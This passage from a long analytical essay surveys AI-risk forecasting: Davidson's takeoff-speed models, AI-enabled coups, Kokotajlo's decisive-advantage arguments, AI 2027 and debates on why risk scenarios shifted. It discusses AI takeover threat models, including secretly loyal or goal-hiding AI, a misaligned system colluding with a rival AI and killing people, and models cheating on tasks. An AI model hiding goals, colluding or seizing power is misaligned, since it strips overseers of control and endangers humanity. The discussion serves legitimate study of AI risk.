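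Some readers concluded instead that if a human dictator were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, a coup that ended the race between developers might prevent something worse. This assumes that the coup would reduce the danger from AI. A dictator in one country may still be racing against another country, and for the reason just given, he may have fewer people watching his systems than the government he replaced. If he keeps power for years, that suggests his AI was aligned, but then the danger of AI takeover was probably low before the coup too.

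Filan hoped that ambitious executives would come to fear their own AI. An executive who plants a secret loyalty in an AI has learned that it can hide its goals, so he should wonder whether it is hiding some from him too. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that an AI coached to pass a particular test may fail one it has never seen, and that the company could keep its best tests to itself. But he conceded that plotters would have to push their AI into the military faster than they otherwise would, and that an executive who feared misalignment would have a reason to hold back. This reassured him only a little, because he expected companies to deploy their systems everywhere without much worry.

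### Davidson's forecasts of takeoff

Before he wrote about coups, Davidson was mainly known for research on the speed of AI progress. He was a senior research fellow at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and a research scientist at the British government's AI Security Institute before he joined Forethought, according to Faster, Please!'s *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*. In March 2021 he published a report on when human-level AI might arrive, and in June he published another on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth.

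If those forecasts count as work on catastrophic risk, Davidson had been doing such work for four years and one month when the coup report appeared. That makes him a newcomer under the five-year rule, though he would be an insider if the cutoff were four years.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (January 2023), Davidson presented a model he had built for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. The model tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that training AI to do all of this work would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20%.

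Davidson expected effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff and thought it could grow a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher. Growth would be this fast because companies would be spending more on chips and research, and AI would be doing some of the research. He estimated that AI able to do a fifth of the economy's cognitive work would already make AI research about 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and that the effect would grow. In his simulations, takeoff took about two and a half times as long without this feedback.

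Davidson called his probabilities unstable and gave several versions, all on the condition that human-level AI arrives by 2100.

| Takeoff takes less than | Measured across the economy | Measured within AI research | Across the economy, if human-level AI needs much less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | | |
| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

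The figures for AI research are lower because the period they measure starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to take over a fifth of AI research before it could do a fifth of the work in the wider economy. He thought AI would probably far surpass professionals within a year of matching them at every cognitive task, unless people chose to go slower, as he thought they should.

None of this requires a sudden jump. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared Davidson's forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, a continuous slope but still terrifying. Alexander had called such forecasts "slow takeoff" and accepted Davidson's view that the name was misleading. Davidson published "Continuous doesn't mean slow" in April 2023.

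### A software intelligence explosion

Two years later he was studying a narrower feedback loop, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind AI and the better systems improve them further, without new chip factories. Ideas get harder to find, so the pace depends on how much software efficiency rises each time cumulative research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, and progress can continue at a steady exponential pace. If efficiency more than doubles, progress accelerates, and if it less than doubles, progress slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, looked at past improvements in AI software and concluded that the feedback could well be strong enough for progress to accelerate.

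In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, published later in 2025, Davidson and a co-author gave about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The least certain part of these guesses is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Davidson had interviewed people about how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become, and he described their answers as especially speculative.

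OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even if it met both targets, research wouldn't necessarily accelerate in the way Davidson modelled, because the acceleration depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### Does a coup need a fast takeoff?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that they made no strong assumptions about the number of leading AI projects, though they thought the risk much higher with only one. Several of the routes to power they describe depend on someone being far ahead. Hackers can seize an army's robots only if they are much better than the people defending them. An executive can hide an AI's loyalty to him most easily if the auditors' AI is weaker than his. Building a secret army requires better weapons research than the rest of the world has.

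The report gives several reasons why one project might pull ahead. Training is becoming more expensive, and a government might merge the leading projects. The first project to automate AI research might also quickly leave its competitors behind, a point that relies on Davidson's earlier research. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. On Davidson's 2023 figures, a six-month delay would put a company ahead by a factor of about 2.2 in effective compute if that grew fivefold a year, and by a factor of ten if it grew a hundredfold. With the larger lead, the group in charge would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage, at least over its own country.

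*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, came out a month before the coup report and connects speed and power more directly. It distinguishes feedback through software, through better chip designs and through building more chip factories, and devotes a section to what this means for the distribution of power. A company with enough chips could run the software loop by itself. Building factories involves suppliers, workers and governments in several countries, so it would be harder for one group to keep the gains or hide what was happening.

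A president who wants a robot army to obey him openly needs enough political power to decide whom the robots obey, but he doesn't need better AI than everyone else. This could happen during a slow takeoff, which would also give the army more time to buy the robots. In 2023 Davidson thought that if AI was aligned, putting it to work across most of the economy would take about ten years, even if its abilities developed in three. In a very fast takeoff, somebody might have superintelligent advisers while most soldiers were still human. "AI-Enabled Coups" addresses this by noting that a few battalions have been enough for past coups and that military competition is likely to speed up automation.

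A slow takeoff would also give courts, legislatures and rival companies more time to object, so it might make the open route both more practical and easier to stop. The secret routes look much more dangerous if takeoff is fast. "AI-Enabled Coups" belongs with the slow-takeoff stories only if one considers just the robot army.

### Finnveden and Hadshar

Lukas Finnveden also did most of his research for the report while working at Open Philanthropy. In December 2020 he published an extrapolation of how language models' test scores might improve as the models grew. Counting from then, he had four years and four months of public work, so he too falls slightly short of being an insider. His research on permanent concentrations of power began later, with "AGI and Lock-in," which he wrote with the physicist Jess Riedel and with Carl Shulman, who had criticized Christiano's views in the debates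 over the earlier scenarios. It first appeared in 2022, though Forethought's edition is dated 2023.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman asked whether anyone could fix the world's direction permanently. Dictators have always died, and their successors have wanted different things. Institutions drift too, because each generation reinterprets the rules. But AI systems don't age, and people could store exact copies of them, correct errors in the copies, and consult the originals when the meaning of a goal became unclear. They thought an institution run by such systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if no rival or disaster could destroy it.

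This argument is about what becomes possible once human-level AI exists, so it holds whether AI took one year or thirty to reach that level. A dictator whose soldiers, officials and heirs are all loyal machines might never lose power, which is why "AI-Enabled Coups" treats one successful coup as a possible catastrophe for humanity, not just for one country.

"AGI and Lock-in" doesn't show Finnveden moving towards a slower takeoff. The clearest sign of his view came after the coup report, in the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Davidson accepted there that it was fair to put more probability than he had on really dramatic explosions, and noted that Finnveden had made a similar point.

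Rose Hadshar was newer to the field. In April 2023 she published an essay with Jan Kulveit on people's conflicting wishes. That October she reviewed the evidence that misaligned AI might seek power, and found it concerning but inconclusive. At Forethought, she wrote with Davidson on whether the West should have only one project to build human-level AI. In March 2025 she, Davidson and MacAskill published *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a note on the feedback loops. *Three types of intelligence explosion* credits Davidson with the original thinking, so her co-authorship is weak evidence of her own forecast, and there is no earlier forecast by her.

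All three authors count as newcomers, but only Hadshar had little connection to the earlier work. They came from organisations that had been working on AI risk for years, and none came from political science with a theory of coups. Shulman, Daniel Kokotajlo and several other established researchers commented on drafts.

Davidson's record fits the common explanation for the new scenarios poorly. He denied that a sudden jump was needed, but he expected AI to go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it in about three years, and to become superintelligent within a year after that. Two years later he was studying an even faster route. He told Filan that AI development would, by default, put enormous power in the hands of a very small number of people, and he wanted to know what they might do with it. He became interested in coups because he expected AI to advance quickly and thought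 humans might still control it, at least for long enough to misuse it.

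## Competing explanations of the shift

By January 2019, two months before Christiano posted *What failure looks like*, researchers were discussing why the arguments for AI risk had changed. Some thought people had revised their forecasts of takeoff. Others thought the field had begun to count more people as members, or that its members were stressing different parts of what they had always believed. More recent explanations include the success of language models and the state of American politics.

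### Changed beliefs about takeoff

The common explanation assumes that people who expect slower progress will worry less about a single winner. Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August 2019). He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, but still gave at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world if it chose to.

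1. In the industrial era, a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world. Ironclad steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and 0.3 years (less than four months) is worth as much as 30 years was then.
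3. Leads of that length are common in technology. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.
4. The leading project can keep its discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. It doesn't have to invent more than the rest of the world combined.
5. Secrets won't leak 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions keeping them will be much the same as today.
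6. The project can go for years without a profit. DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year, and its parent company kept paying.

In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. Spying, sales and leaks shrink the front-runner's one-year lead to six months, but he estimated that those six months would equal 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he had assumed, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution for six months to match the 30-year lead in his first premise.

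Kokotajlo worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project might conquer the world, but he didn't expect a group of humans to do so. He thought a project that managed to align its AI might hold back and perhaps help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

Christiano disputed the fourth and sixth premises in the comments. He thought AI progress came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other people's software, so a project that wanted to stay ahead would have to trade for them. He argued that secretive projects could survive in 2019 because they made little of value, but that once AI was transforming the economy, a project that sold its products would grow far faster than one that kept them to itself. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole AI economy and spend the money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull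 far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could.

A few months after posting, Kokotajlo found a more basic mistake that he thought none of the commenters had noticed. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so they need a year to catch up. If progress speeds up tenfold, they discover 1,000 a year and catch up in about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century, unless the leader made a large share of the discoveries itself.

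When LessWrong reviewed its 2019 posts, he explained the mistake and recommended against including his own post. He still held the first three premises, and thought a single company doing 30% of the important research at the start of takeoff could probably take over. He imagined the company gaining control of the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks rather than war, probably after its own AI systems had taken control of the company. He also wrote that the most plausible catastrophe was now perhaps a version of the second half of Christiano's 2019 post, in which many AI systems turn on people together. He had moved towards one of the new scenarios, but didn't say that he now expected slower progress.

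His best-known work, *AI 2027*, came out on 3 April 2025. He wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, by half at first and about fiftyfold less than two years later. China steals one of the models early in 2027, so OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival is only a few months.

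*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing with a misaligned system, which makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system it can trust, and a small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. The second ending is close to the danger that Davidson and his co-authors described twelve days later, although *AI 2027* is mainly about very fast progress.

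Kokotajlo had been writing publicly about these questions for at least five years and seven months by then, so he was an insider. He doesn't fit the explanation that researchers wrote the new scenarios because they had given up on a fast takeoff. In 2019 he defended the view that a single winner was a danger while assuming a soft takeoff, and in 2025 he co-wrote the most widely read story of a fast one. His co-author Alexander had described the automated economy in 2016 but expected superintelligence to arrive before it could develop.

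### Did the basic assumptions change?

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, thought the arguments had changed fundamentally. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he contrasted the sudden intelligence explosion described by Bostrom and Yudkowsky with Christiano's scenario of many slightly misaligned systems, and said that many of the most prominent people had stopped making Bostrom's arguments. If the old and new arguments share little except their conclusion, an outsider may suspect that people settled on the conclusion first.

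Sammy Martin, who later catalogued takeover scenarios with Sam Clarke, replied in early 2020. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he argued that people had become less confident of a sudden jump but had kept their other assumptions. The old argument was that if an AI better than humans at everything appeared in the present world, it would improve itself very quickly. Christiano agreed. He told 80,000 Hours that people roughly agreed about what would happen once human-level AI existed, and mainly disagreed about how much the world would change beforehand.

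Martin used three older technologies to show when jumps happen. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways and improved step by step, which is the usual pattern. Aircraft went from useless to useful within a few years, largely because few people had been working on them. Nuclear weapons jumped because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. AI is too valuable for people to neglect as they neglected aircraft, so Martin thought the dispute was about whether intelligence has a threshold like a chain reaction's. He saw no clear reason to expect one, but admitted that this was hard to judge before anyone had built the technology.

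He also noted that continuous progress can bring superintelligence sooner. If AI speeds up research well before it reaches human level, and the remaining problems are equally hard either way, researchers finish earlier than they would if the help arrived all at once at the end. Knowing that progress is continuous therefore reveals little about how much time is left. Martin quoted Kokotajlo on quiet companies to show that one project could still win.

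Martin's account of the arguments is convincing, but he doesn't identify anyone whose confidence fell. He compared Yudkowsky's writing from 2008 with Christiano's from a decade later, and the two men still disagreed in 2021. Confidence can fall across a field without anyone changing their mind. If ten researchers expect a fast takeoff and thirty who expect a slow one join them, the share expecting a fast takeoff drops from 100% to 25%.

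Interviews from about the same time have this limitation too. The Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists* summarises AI Impacts' conversations with four optimistic researchers, who were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities fairly unlikely. The interviews show what the four thought then, but not whether any of them had changed their mind.

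We also can't infer a writer's forecast from a scenario. The LessWrong post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) describes a world in which takeoff is smooth, AI systems are fairly kind and defenders catch the ones that run out of control. Its writer still guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, because some digital minds would copy themselves and grab resources faster than others, and their descendants would eventually take what humans live on. A footnote calls all the starting assumptions "very unrealistic". The writer adopts them to argue against people who expect decentralised progress to turn out fine. In 2019, Christiano had similarly kept his story close to business as usual for readers who doubted a fast takeoff.

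### A wider boundary

One reply to Adamczewski's essay proposed that the field had grown to include people it used to leave out. Some people in 2010 surely thought the main danger of AI was that bad people would use it. According to the reply, such people were now "inside the fence more than before", rather than having suddenly appeared or started talking.

People who doubt an overnight takeoff could enter the field even if nobody decided to let them in. Someone who hears one argument for AI risk and finds it weak will probably work on something else. When the only argument in circulation involves an overnight takeoff, people who doubt that premise will tend to leave, and those who remain will seem to agree. Once there are several arguments, a person can reject that one and stay because of another.

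If this explanation is right, we should find authors who made much the same argument before they belonged to the field. Dafoe did, since he wrote about military and economic competition in his master's thesis long before he contacted Bostrom. Kasirzadeh had worked on the social harms of AI before she connected them to existential risk. But the field's boundary didn't have to move to include Christiano, Critch or Kulveit, who were already well inside it when they wrote their scenarios. Even Hanson, the field's best-known critic of a local takeoff, was already arguing with Yudkowsky on a shared blog in 2008.

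According to the same reply, the old and new worries may not divide neatly by speed. Early researchers asked how an AI could keep its values while rewriting itself, which is a problem at any speed. Arms races are a newer worry, but countries race partly because they expect a sudden gain in AI ability that will reward whoever reaches it first.

### A change of emphasis

Ngo (2019) counted at least six arguments for working on AI safety in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, published on 21 January 2019. He had noticed how much people's reasons varied at a conference on beneficial AI earlier that month. In the discussion below the post, he listed several changes he thought he had seen over the previous decade, including less talk of AI that rewrites itself, more talk of what happens as hardware scales up, and a larger share of researchers expecting a slow takeoff. He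 warned that he was a newcomer with a limited view of the field's history.

Ngo offered three possible reasons for the shift. New people might have joined the field because of the original arguments, disagreed with them and come up with their own. Some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. Or readers might have misunderstood those proponents, who had perhaps stressed some of their beliefs more than others. He would have been surprised if any single reason accounted for most of the changes.

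A participant from the field's early days favoured the last reason. This person recalled that early researchers wanted a singleton partly because they expected one AI to leap ahead, but also because they feared that a world of competing powers might end badly whatever anyone did. Bostrom's 2004 paper supports this recollection, since he proposed a singleton as the only permanent remedy for ruinous competition. On this view, the later multipolar scenarios describe in detail a danger that a singleton was supposed to prevent.

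Another commenter attributed the shift mostly to a change in emphasis, and a little to Ngo's other two reasons, and offered a possible reason for the timing. In this account, researchers once thought that nobody could build a superintelligence directly, so they needed a mechanism to get there, and self-improving AI was the obvious candidate. Then programs began to beat people at one narrow task after another. If taking over the world requires 5 mental abilities instead of 500, engineers can build all 5 themselves, without an AI that rewrites its own code.

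Ngo thought the shift would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety whether it came from new people or from people changing their minds, because when a field keeps its conclusion but replaces its reasons, its members may be rationalising. The early participant replied that every healthy field has some of both. Ngo later reported that his views had shifted significantly and that he now saw several of his six arguments as parts of one.

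An explanation based on a change in emphasis is easy to support after the fact, because people who have written for twenty years have mentioned nearly everything somewhere. It is stronger when the early writer clearly gave the point some weight, as Bostrom did with competition, writing a paper on it and then a chapter of *Superintelligence*. The explanation can't cover people such as Duvenaud, who had no earlier work in the field to re-emphasise.

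*From paperclips to bombs* attempts to measure a change of emphasis. Its researchers collected 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They wrote 32 sample sentences about "abstract" risks, such as nanobots turning the Earth into paperclips, and 32 about "tangible" ones, such as users getting a chatbot to produce harmful content. A program then labelled each post by which set it more closely resembled.

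The posts shifted towards tangible risks by a statistically significant amount after ChatGPT came out, and a little further after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the full range of risks, so the forum hadn't split into two camps. These results fit a change of emphasis prompted by events, at least for misuse. They are much weaker evidence about the scenarios discussed here, because "tangible" meant misuse of current systems, and the program might well have classified a story about automated companies starving humanity as abstract. The study also begins in November 2021, after Christiano's and Critch's scenarios had appeared, and it didn't measure anyone's view of takeoff.

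### Events

Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Those who give great weight to the very distant future call themselves longtermists, and for years many of them worked mainly on preventing human extinction. Michelle Hutchinson noticed them turning to dangers that would probably leave humanity alive, especially extreme concentrations of power. She asked why in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 May 2026.

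She gave three reasons that might justify the change. The first was that alignment looked more promising. Ten years earlier, it had seemed possible that AI wouldn't understand human goals at all. Now language models could usually work out what someone wanted from a short, vague request. When they misbehaved, people could often see why, as when a model cheats to finish its task.

Her second reason was that progress had been continuous and "medium-fast." If AI became superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan how to use it to gain power. If it took many decades, governments could adapt. At a medium-fast pace, a few people have time to see what is coming and prepare, but governments may not have time to stop them. Unlike the common explanation, this implies that slower progress makes a human power grab more likely only up to a point.

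The third reason was American politics. Hutchinson thought the federal government was unusually hostile to safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected at this stage.

Hutchinson also listed causes that might have changed people's minds without giving them a good reason. The turnover of OpenAI's board had made the ambitions of AI companies hard to ignore. American society had become more divided, so protecting democracy felt more urgent. Longtermists also have a motive, perhaps unconscious, to talk about concentrated power, because many people who don't care about the distant future, or who find extinction far-fetched, will readily support a campaign against it. Hutchinson was inclined to give such risks somewhat more weight than before, but suspected she was partly following the mood around her.

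Only her second reason concerns takeoff, and there she was describing how AI had developed so far, not a change in anyone's forecast. Her post is also about which problems people choose to work on. Events between 2023 and early 2025 may help explain why coups drew so much attention in 2025, but they can't explain what Christiano wrote in 2019.

Commenters disagreed about what needed explaining. Tobias Häberli agreed that there had been a shift in the past two years, but remembered effective altruists being unusually preoccupied with extinction just before it, more than they had been a decade earlier. Ben Millwood had started with a simple story in which everyone dies, added other dangers as he thought in more detail, and assumed that the community had done the same. Jordan Arel suggested that people who cared most about extinction had stopped calling themselves longtermists, which would again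 have changed who counted as one.

MacAskill, by then at Forethought, objected to treating AI takeover as a risk of extinction. He thought humans would survive in most worlds where they lost power to AI, since keeping some alive would take almost no resources. He thought the important question was who or what would be in charge. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 would prevent life from Earth from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation.

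He also reported a small survey he had run at the Existential Security Summit in February 2026. He asked people to imagine assigning a very capable person to one of nine areas and to rank the areas by priority. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. AI's effect on how people reason and cooperate tied for third with governance after AGI, and biological risks came fifth.

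Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of the summit. Without the same survey from an earlier year, we can't tell whether anyone's ranking had changed. The question was also about where to send one more person, and the answer depends on how many people already work on each problem. MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and AI safety researchers still devoted 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled work to AI safety as to AI-enabled concentration of power. Someone who considers misalignment the greater danger could therefore still reasonably send the next recruit to work on coups.
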